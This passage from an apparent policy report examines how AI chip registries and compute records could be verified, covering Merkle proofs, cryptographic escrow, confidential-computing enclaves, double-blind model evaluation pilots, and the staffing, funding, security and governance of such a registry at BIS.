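A company could commit to a million chip records with a single hash of the whole file. But to prove that one chip was in the file, it would have to hand over the other 999,999 entries as well. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs. With four records, A to D, the company calculates:

hash AB = hash of (hash A + hash B)

hash CD = hash of (hash C + hash D)

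root = hash of (hash AB + hash CD)

Here "+" means joining two strings end to end. The company publishes only the root. To prove later that record C belongs to the tree, it gives the regulator C (with its random number), hash D and hash AB. The regulator hashes C, combines the result with hash D to get hash CD, and combines that with hash AB. If the final hash equals the published root, C was in the original set. The regulator learns nothing about the contents of A, B or D.

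The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so doubling the number of records adds only 32 bytes:

| Records | Hashes in the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 64 bytes |
| 1,024 (2^10) | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,048,576 (2^20) | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 33,554,432 (2^25) | 25 | 800 bytes |

A tree of the last size would have room for every AI chip in the world.

### Logs that only grow

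The web already depends on such trees. A bank's website shows browsers a certificate in which a "certificate authority" vouches for the site's identity. In 2011, hackers broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and issued themselves a certificate for Google's sites, which someone then used to spy on people in Iran. Google's engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record certificates in Merkle trees.

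Each log's operator regularly signs and publishes a new root. Anyone can ask for a short proof that the new tree contains everything in the old one, so the operator can add certificates but can't quietly change or remove them. Chrome and Safari reject public certificates that lack evidence of logging.

The logs help a website's owner find a false certificate, but they don't stop an authority from issuing one. In 2015, Google used them to discover a certificate for google.com that a Symantec subsidiary had issued without permission. The logs only help if someone checks them. In 2025, the internet company Cloudflare learned that a Croatian authority had issued unauthorized certificates for one of its addresses, and the earliest had been in the public logs for more than a year.

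A chip registry could copy much of this. Owners could look for chips falsely listed under their names, and manufacturers could refuse to repair a chip without proof that it was in the log. But chip records are mostly confidential, so the registry would publish only its roots and send each owner the proofs for its own chips. This would protect trade secrets, but far fewer people would check the log. Users would also have to compare the roots they received, because otherwise a dishonest operator could show each government a different log.

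### Committing to an inventory before revealing it

A state could also commit to a full list of its data centers long before it was ready to show it to a rival. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, describes such a scheme for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites at the start of negotiations, but North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would become a target list if the talks collapsed. Under the escrow, North Korea would write the full declaration, publish only the root of its Merkle tree, and reveal sites one at a time as the talks progressed.

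The design covers empty land as well as real sites. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, over a map of North Korea and give every point its own entry. They expected only 100 to 200 real sites, so nearly all the entries would be commitments that no site was there. If the United States suspected a hidden site, it would name the coordinates and North Korea would open that entry. If the entry listed a site, inspectors would visit it when its turn came. If it listed none, they would make a special inspection, and any weapons work they found there would prove that the original declaration was false.

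The same method would work for data centers. An equally fine grid over the contiguous United States would have about 5 million points, so each proof would take 23 hashes. An entry can also have layers, so the state could first reveal that a site exists, and reveal the number and models of its chips only before an inspection.

Chips move too often for one declaration to stay accurate. In the North Korean plan, the government would freeze movements between sites, but no government could freeze its chip market for long. A government could instead make a new commitment every quarter. Philippe and colleagues suggest signing each new commitment together with a hash of the previous one, which binds the state to its whole history of declarations.

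For AI, the escrow would probably be most useful for chip counts and for small or military sites, since satellites can already find the largest data centers. Its value also depends on who chooses which entries to open, because a state that first opens the entries for sites everyone knows about provides little evidence about the rest.

Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, choose the entries to check at random. In their example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to keep at least 200 empty, and publishes a separate hash for each of 200 empty silos. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as the EuroMillions lottery, determines which two entries the state reveals. Revealing two helps to expose duplicates. The state then opens one of the two silos for commercial satellites to photograph. If 50 of the 200 listed silos secretly held missiles, each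 opening would have a one-in-four chance of exposing one. Ten openings over five years would have a 94 percent chance of exposing at least one.

A state that promised to keep some of its chips in storage could use the same draw without waiting for a treaty. But a satellite can't detect whether a server inside a building is running, so the state would need to invite witnesses or set up a trustworthy video link.

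### Testing records without reading them

An escrow eventually reveals every entry, but a company may never want to reveal a workload log, let alone a training transcript. It could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines such proofs with commitments to track warheads. Harack and colleagues consider zero-knowledge proofs close to ideal for AI verification in principle, but found in 2025 that they took too much computation to use at scale.

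Confidential computing is much more practical. A chip with this feature encrypts the data in its working memory, creating a protected area, or "enclave", that even the computer's owner can't read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties who distrust each other can use one:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a private key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
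2. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software that it loads. The chip signs the hashes, a step known as attestation.
3. Each party builds the same software from its public source code and checks that its own hashes match the signed ones.
4. The parties then send in their encrypted data. The program runs and releases only the results they agreed on, and the machine shuts down.

A regulator could use this method to add up the FLOP in a company's workload log and learn only whether the total was above 10^25.

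The parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider not to collude, because Trask and colleagues say the protection fails if they do. Two companies renting a machine from a third may accept that risk, but it is much harder for China to accept if American companies designed the chip and run the cloud. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) says that confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but that "it might be foolhardy" to rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

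Governments can already use enclaves to combine statistics. The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a system for England's National Disease Registration Service and the US National Cancer Institute. Each side calculates its own totals, and an enclave adds them together so that neither side sees the other's raw numbers. The system then adds a little random noise to each result and hides any result below five.

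Two countries could add up their chip registries in the same way, but they would need much more noise. Noise that conceals one patient typically changes a count by about one. To conceal whether a company with 10,000 chips is in the total, the noise would have to change the count by roughly 10,000, which could hide the shortfall that the checker is looking for.

### A data center on neutral ground

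For secrets that rival states would not trust to a commercial cloud, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center, which both sides would inspect, guard and monitor, preferably in a third country. It would work like this:

1. While the declaring party's own data center runs its jobs, trusted hardware there produces commitments to the code, inputs and outputs. The checking party receives only the commitments.
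2. The declaring party later sends the encrypted records to the neutral data center.
3. Computers there hash the records and confirm that they match the commitments.
4. The checking party's tests run on the records. The contents of the tests can stay secret too.
5. Both sides receive the agreed results, and the center deletes the records.

The declaring party can't substitute an altered log at step 2, because its hash would not match. But even short results can leak information. If a checker can ask unlimited questions like "Does the company have more than this many chips?", 20 answers are enough to find any number up to about a million. So the agreement would have to limit the questions as well as the answers.

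Some questions may need human judgment. Harack and colleagues suggest letting a few assessors examine the records inside the center and report only whether each one complies. In the most sensitive cases, the assessors might have to be isolated for years afterwards, because nobody can erase what they remember. Harack and colleagues call this unworkable in most situations.

Construction could plausibly start now, but Harack and colleagues know of no public, robust solution to some of the security problems. The host country could seize the building, and anyone with physical access to the machines might be able to defeat their encryption. To limit the damage, each side might reserve the right to wipe the memory or destroy the computers. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters will be able to get around the technical methods, on and off the chip, until there has been much more research.

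### What the demonstrations showed

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tested part of this idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how the partners ran an AI evaluation on an H100 with confidential computing. Before the test, both sides reviewed and approved the code and sent their files to the enclave through encrypted channels.

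The test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so most of the time went to getting people to agree on what to run.

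The pilot therefore showed that two organizations could jointly approve and run a computation in an enclave. It did not protect any real secrets, and the outside researcher could see the model's full design. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the pilot missed "the central milestone" of protecting both sides' confidential material. Harack's claim that the approach "could be applied at scale today" seems too optimistic, because the pilot's report listed large clusters as future work and warned that the timing of messages between GPUs might leak information about a model.

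*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind and its partners had tested a proprietary Gemini model on confidential questions, without Google seeing the questions or the evaluators seeing the model's weights. The questions came from Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks.

This is much stronger evidence, since both sides had something to lose. But Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators' protection depended on the chip manufacturers not helping Google. An independent cloud provider would have made collusion harder.

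Both pilots tested how a model answered questions, not whether a compute record was accurate. An enclave alone also doesn't show that the weights loaded into it are the ones the developer sells to customers. The developer would have to commit to a hash of the weights in each place, so that a checker could compare the two hashes. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on further evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, which should help inform voluntary standards.

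### Unaltered does not mean true

If a company logs 60 days for a job that took 30, then hashes, signs and timestamps the log, the cryptographic checks will all succeed, because they prove only that nobody has changed the record since. An enclave that computes totals from the log would include the false figure.

Commitments still make lying harder, because the company has to decide what to claim before it knows what the inspectors will check. It can't rewrite the log after the utility hands over its power readings.

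Omissions are harder to catch, because a Merkle tree can prove that a record is in the set but not that the set is complete. Harack and colleagues point out that a party can show inspectors one information system while keeping the important records in a secret second one. A chip registry could partly solve this by using the same kind of grid as the escrow. Each owner would make an entry for every serial number the manufacturers had produced, marking it "ours" or "not ours". A chip that nobody claimed would stand out, and an owner found with a chip it had marked "not ours" couldn't say it had forgotten to file an entry.

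Blockchain registries have the same limits. A blockchain is an append-only log that many computers maintain together, so no single operator can rewrite it. This could appeal to rival governments that don't trust each other to run a registry. But if a reseller records a chip as being in Johor after sending it to Shenzhen, every copy of the log will show the false location.

Some proposals tie blockchain entries to the hardware. Harack and colleagues cite one by Islam and Kundu that uses a physical unclonable function, the device fingerprint described earlier. This could help prove which chip an entry refers to, but not where the chip is or who is using it. A few governments could get most of a blockchain's benefit more simply by each keeping a copy of an ordinary log and signing every new root.

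### Cryptography that can be replaced

Chip records may have to stay trustworthy for decades, which is longer than some cryptography lasts. Harack and colleagues expect that quantum computers will force individual algorithms to be replaced, but that commitments and signatures will still work with new ones. NIST published its first standards for quantum-resistant cryptography in August 2024. The need to replace older algorithms became more pressing on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses do not affect the quantum-resistant standards.

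The damage to a registry would depend on which tool failed:

| What fails | What someone could do | How to limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Forge a sale or backdate one | Timestamp and re-sign old records with a new method before the old one fails |
| Hash function | Prepare two records with the same hash and later reveal the more convenient one | Commit to the old records again with a new function before the old one fails |
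| Encryption | Read logs that they copied years earlier | Keep fewer copies; new encryption can't protect copies already taken |

Signatures and hashes have to be repaired early, because re-signing a record that could already have been forged proves very little. Researchers produced the first two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017, many years after cryptographers began to expect that the hash function would be broken. AI systems may now find weaknesses with much less warning.

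Using several methods from the start is therefore safer. Philippe and colleagues describe ways to combine hash functions so that a commitment stays secure as long as at least one of the functions does. Rival states could each choose a function they trusted. Every record should also name the methods that protect it, so that the operator can find and update vulnerable records.

The keys inside chips may be the hardest to replace, because the manufacturer burns a secret into the hardware and has to vouch for each public key. If the signature method behind those keys failed, an attacker could impersonate an enclave, or a chip in a location check. Inspectors would then have to fall back on serial numbers and physical examination until the manufacturer found a fix.

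## What it takes to run these systems

Re-signing millions of chip records before a signature method fails takes staff, money and a current list of the records, as does most of a registry's other work. In the United States, that work would probably fall to BIS, whose analysts were still combining search results by hand in spreadsheets in 2024.

### Ordinary ways to fail

A registry with excellent cryptography can still fail for ordinary reasons:

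| Requirement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Shared identifiers for chips, companies and sites | Two databases list the same server and nobody notices |
| A common machine-readable format | Staff retype reports or never compare them |
| Automatic validation | Impossible entries pile up until nobody trusts the rest |
| A correction procedure | An honest owner stays under suspicion because of a typing mistake |
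| Tiered access | A clerk with one question can download every company's holdings |
| Account security | An outsider reports a false transfer in an owner's name |
| Offline backups | One attack or fire destroys the only record of who had what |
| Staff who follow up alerts | Software detects a diversion and nobody acts |
| Stable funding | Entries go out of date in the first lean year |

Companies are harder to identify than chips. The same company's name may be spelled several ways, and some search fields in BIS's licensing database required an exact match in 2024, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company filed under "Incorporated". Financial regulators had a similar problem in the 2008 crisis, when they struggled to add up what banks owed one another. They responded by creating the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that is unique to each organization worldwide. More than two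 million organizations have one. The code's record can list a company's ultimate parent, which data-center operators need to know under the November rule on remote access. Sites need codes too, because one address may cover several buildings with different owners.

A common format lets software compare reports from different companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes one for customer checks, with separate fields for the customer's owners, sites, declared use and any warning signs. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that laws should set the limits on AI and technical standards should specify how to show compliance. Their format describes AI models, so someone would still have to write one for chips. But they point to a useful precedent, the software bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a program's components.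 It spread through a US executive order and government purchasing rules, without a treaty. The US government could likewise rent computing only from companies that keep chip records in a standard format.

Software can then check each entry as it arrives. It can reject entries that list a serial number no manufacturer issued, a sale date before the chip left the factory, or a seller that doesn't own the chip. It can also flag an entry that puts 10,000 H100s in a building with a two-megawatt power supply, since the chips would draw about ten megawatts.

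Resellers need a way to correct mistakes in their reports, with a deadline for the registry to respond and someone independent to appeal to. Otherwise a company could lose its next export license over a wrong digit. Corrections should require as much evidence as sales, because a smuggler who can't report a false sale may file a false correction instead.

Validation also determines how many people the registry needs. Suppose a registry of a million chips produces 10,000 alerts a year, and each takes half a day to resolve. That work would take 5,000 working days a year, or about 23 full-time staff. If software can resolve nine out of ten alerts using freight papers and repair logs, two or three people can handle the rest.

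### Stolen permits and invented owners

The European Union learned about account security from thefts of emissions allowances, permits that each let a company emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. Each country originally ran its own registry, linked to the others. In January 2010, fraudsters emailed account holders links to fake registry websites, then used the stolen passwords to transfer allowances. A year later, thieves stole allowances from accounts in several countries. In the Czech Republic, the registry's offices were evacuated because of a bomb threat the day before a local company found 475,000 allowances missing.

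On January 19, 2011, the European Commission suspended most transfers in every national registry. Officials estimated the losses at about two million allowances, worth around €30 million. Registries could reopen only after showing that they met minimum security standards. A single Union Registry replaced the national ones in 2012. It had stronger sign-in checks, required approval by a second person, and delayed many transfers by 26 hours so that owners had time to notice a theft.

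Allowances exist only as registry entries, so whoever controls the entry can sell the allowance. Controlling a chip's entry doesn't give a thief the chip, but a smuggler could use an honest company's account to record that it received 500 chips that actually went to China. Requiring a second person to approve each transfer and delaying it by a day would make this harder. These steps would be little trouble for owners, since most rarely sell chips.

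A registry that doesn't check its entries can accumulate false ones. For most of its history, the UK's company register, Companies House, had little power to question what people filed. In 2018, the campaign group Global Witness found that the register listed more than 4,000 people under the age of two as controlling companies. Simple validation would have flagged those entries, but it would not have stopped Kevin Brewer, a businessman who registered companies in politicians' names to show how easy it was. A court fined him in 2018, in what the government called the first conviction of its kind.

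In 2023 Parliament passed a law giving the registrar stronger powers to question and reject filings, and identity checks became compulsory for new directors in November 2025. By then the register held more than five million companies, whose existing directors also had to be checked. A chip registry would avoid much of that work by verifying each company before letting it open an account.

### What BIS can do today

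BIS has grown, but much of the growth went to work other than export controls. Its funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog. More than half of the new positions went to an office that protects US communications technology from foreign threats. The unit that reviews export licenses grew only from 217 positions to 218 over the same period, while the number of applications it processed rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023.

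In 2023, BIS carried out 1,509 end-use checks, in which officials confirm that a foreign buyer is genuine or that goods are where they should be. The checks covered everything from firearms to semiconductors. The Commerce Department inspector general's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) examined how BIS used such checks to enforce its controls on Russia and Belarus. It found weaknesses at every stage, from choosing high-risk shipments to documenting the results and penalizing violators, and made six recommendations. A chip registry would send its alerts to BIS too, though the audit was not about AI chips.

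BIS's data is spread across several systems. The agency processes license applications in an unclassified system, then sends them to other departments through a classified one run by the Defense Department. It keeps its reports on whether foreign buyers are trustworthy on a separate classified website. Energy Department officials told GAO that they don't always know when such a report exists, so an official could recommend approving a sale without seeing BIS's doubts about the buyer.

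Much of the detailed evidence about the technology at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dates from 2024. At that time, its core systems were about 18 years old, its licensing database could search for only one company at a time, and its investigators' system couldn't search the text inside documents. BIS has made some changes since, including shutting down the old version of its license-filing software in June 2025. But in July 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods* still described the agency's technology as outdated.

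BIS can match license applications against its lists of suspect companies and against declared shipments. But without site inventories or records of resales abroad, it can't routinely trace serial numbers.

BIS also lacks some commercial data. *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes how BIS learned that Huawei had arranged to get millions of chip dies from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. A firm that takes chips apart found the evidence and told TSMC, which told BIS.

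### Money that arrives every year

The administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal 2027, nearly double the $235 million enacted for 2026, according to Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that its enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The request would increase the enforcement unit's positions from 299 to 669 and its officials overseas from 25 to 65, according to Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*.

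BIS may not get the full request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $414.2 million for the agency, about 8 percent less. The year before, the administration asked for $303 million, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and BIS received about three-quarters of that.

BIS officials said that volatile budgets also discouraged them from forecasting more than a year ahead. The bureau last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016, and the employees who worked on it had left by the time GAO asked about it. GAO still recommended a new plan, and the Commerce Department agreed. The recommendation is sound, because an agency can't show Congress what it needs without a plan.

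Funding can also stop. During one lapse in government funding, BIS gave priority to license applications that were urgent for national security or safety, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Processing Focusing on National Security, Safety*. A registry can't catch up as easily after a shutdown. If it stops recording transfers for six weeks, every inspection and return request during those weeks relies on old entries.

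An annual fee on registered chips would be a steadier source of funding for a registry than fines. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in April that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, more than its entire 2026 budget. But a few large cases can make up most of the total, which makes fines a poor source of regular funding. A registry that depended on fines would also earn more from violations than from accurate records.

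### Who should run the registry

CSET's recommendation that one body keep track of every chip's intended location leaves open who that should be. The main candidates have quite different weaknesses:

| Operator | Conflicts of interest | Legal power | Cost | Foreign trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency, such as BIS | No sales to protect, but open to political pressure | Strong: licenses, investigations and fines | Falls on taxpayers unless it charges fees | Low among rivals, mixed among allies |
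| Chip designers | Serious: reporting a customer may lose a sale | Mostly contracts, plus control of repairs and software | Probably lowest, since they already have the serial numbers | Low where governments suspect US control |
| Accredited third party | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Only what a regulator or contract gives it | Easy to pass on to industry | Better if local firms can take part |
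| International body | Few commercial ones, but members may block findings | None until states agree on it | Highest, with the slowest start | Probably highest |

Foreign trust matters even for a purely American registry, because many of its chips would be abroad. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that tracking requirements could encourage buyers to seek chips from more neutral countries. It compares this with Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidering purchases of the American F-35 fighter jet, partly over control of its software. This is a reasonable long-term concern, but for now few companies can offer a comparable AI chip.

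A registry for US export controls would probably work best if chip designers supplied the serial numbers, an accredited third party ran the database, and BIS set the rules and investigated. Nvidia would then not have to decide whether to report its own customers. A treaty between rivals would need an international operator, since China is unlikely to accept a registry that answers to the Commerce Department.

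### Private auditors with government accreditation

BIS could also accredit private firms to check exporters and their customers, much as accountants audit public companies. No such system exists yet. Aarne and Grunewald set out the idea for IAPS in March 2026, and *Near-Term Verification Methods* explains what the auditors could do:

1. BIS publishes standards and a list of accredited auditors.
2. An auditor picks a random sample of an exporter's chips and traces them through contracts, freight papers and warehouse records to the final site.
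3. It checks that the exporter investigated its customers, and may inspect a data center in person or by video.
4. It uploads a standard report to a BIS website for automatic checks.
5. BIS staff read the high-risk reports and decide whether to investigate.

The tracing in step 2 borrows from schemes that certify sustainable commodities. *Near-Term Verification Methods* expects it to work only against cheaters of low or moderate sophistication, because people can forge documents. The tracing would also mostly cover direct sales by American companies, since BIS would need foreign governments' help to follow later resales. Local auditors would be more useful for checking a customer's business, because they can read the local records.

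An auditor may go easy on a company that hires it. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Under the existing system, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. The experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited polluted less.

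Chip auditors should work under the same rules, with BIS assigning the auditors and exporters paying into a common fund. BIS would still need enough staff to recheck their work. It reviewed the compliance programs of only four semiconductor-related companies between fiscal 2022 and May 2024.

### Exchanging records between countries

National registries can catch a chip that disappears between them without sharing all their data. The EU already tracks alcohol, tobacco and fuel this way when they cross borders before anyone has paid the tax. The sender files an electronic record of the shipment, which gets a unique code. The recipient must confirm delivery within five working days of arrival, and a missing confirmation is a warning to the authorities.

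Suppose Taiwan notifies Malaysia that 800 listed chips left for Johor on June 3, and Malaysia replies on June 9 that 792 arrived. Both countries then know which eight to look for, without either seeing the other's full registry. CSIS proposes data-sharing agreements and joint investigations with the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong, where diversion is a particular concern. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Crow, 2026), offered in June, would have BIS build modern systems for sharing data with foreign partners.

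The emissions thefts show that when registries are linked, a thief could enter through a weak national system and move allowances to accounts elsewhere. Countries that exchange bank-account data for tax purposes sensibly allow a country with inadequate data protection to send records but not receive them. A chip network could apply the same rule and also delay transfers from registries that fail a security test.

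A country with three data centers could use a shared system instead of its own software, as EU members do with the Union Registry, which the Commission runs while national officials deal with account holders. The country would still need a law requiring owners to report, a few trained officials and access to inspectors. Visiting teams could do much of the inspecting. BIS sends pairs of agents to countries where it has no permanent officer, and a pair can complete 25 to 30 checks in a week. Countries with very few chips could also report less often, as the IAEA allows for states with very little nuclear material.

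Wasi and colleagues warn that technical standards can shut out small companies and poorer countries, especially when large companies shape the standards around their own products. They recommend open formats, free working examples and help with training. A simple web form would also help, by letting a reseller with 40 chips file reports without hiring a programmer.

### Power and secrets in one place

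A government could misuse a central registry by delaying a critic's transfers while approving everyone else's, without falsifying any entries. Officials can also repurpose an existing registry far more easily than they could build one.

The registry would also attract spies. In 2023, hackers whom US officials linked to China broke into the email account of the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS.

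Tiered access limits both dangers. A customs officer could enter a serial number and learn only whether the chip may leave the country. An auditor would see one company's entries, and a few investigators could search everything after recording a reason. The system should log every search in a record that the searcher can't delete, and an outside inspector should review a sample of the searches. Merkle proofs, described earlier, would let an owner check its own entries without seeing anyone else's.

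The law should also define the registry's purpose, make other uses of its data a crime and let companies challenge decisions in court. US tax records have had such protection for decades, but Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the tax agency, still leaked the returns of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people. He received a five-year prison sentence in 2024. Because punishment cannot undo a leak, the registry should collect as little data as it can. It needs a record of who owns each chip and where it is, but workload logs can stay with the data center until a checker has a reason to ask for them.

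None of this would restrain a government that ignores its own courts. Separate national registries would at least prevent such a government from controlling all the records, though they would do little for companies inside its own country. People who live under such a government have good reason to oppose a registry there, even if they would accept one elsewhere.

### Known costs and guesses

Official budgets cover only part of the cost of these systems:

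| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's enforcement unit, fiscal 2026 | $122 million | Official budget figure |
| 370 more enforcement positions | $179 million a year | Official request |
| Modernizing BIS's technology | $25 million a year for four or five years | Estimates by BIS officials and CSIS |
| Servers for location checks | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | Research estimate |
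| Staff for a chip registry | About $24 million a year | Rough calculation, explained below |

The technology figure has some support. BIS officials estimated in 2024 that they needed $25 million a year for four years. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* had earlier suggested the same annual amount for five years, based on similar projects at other agencies. Both estimates cover BIS's existing work, so a chip registry would cost extra. BIS's 2025 budget request asked for only $3.5 million to begin modernizing.

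The last row is a guess. The enforcement request comes to about $484,000 per new position, which presumably includes equipment and overseas costs as well as pay. At that rate, a registry with 50 staff would cost about $24 million a year. That is about $1.20 a year for each of the world's 20 million or so AI chips, compared with roughly $30,000 to buy an H100. Even if the registry needed ten times as many people, an annual fee of $12 per chip would pay for them. The calculation leaves out inspections and the time companies spend on reporting, which could easily cost more than the registry.
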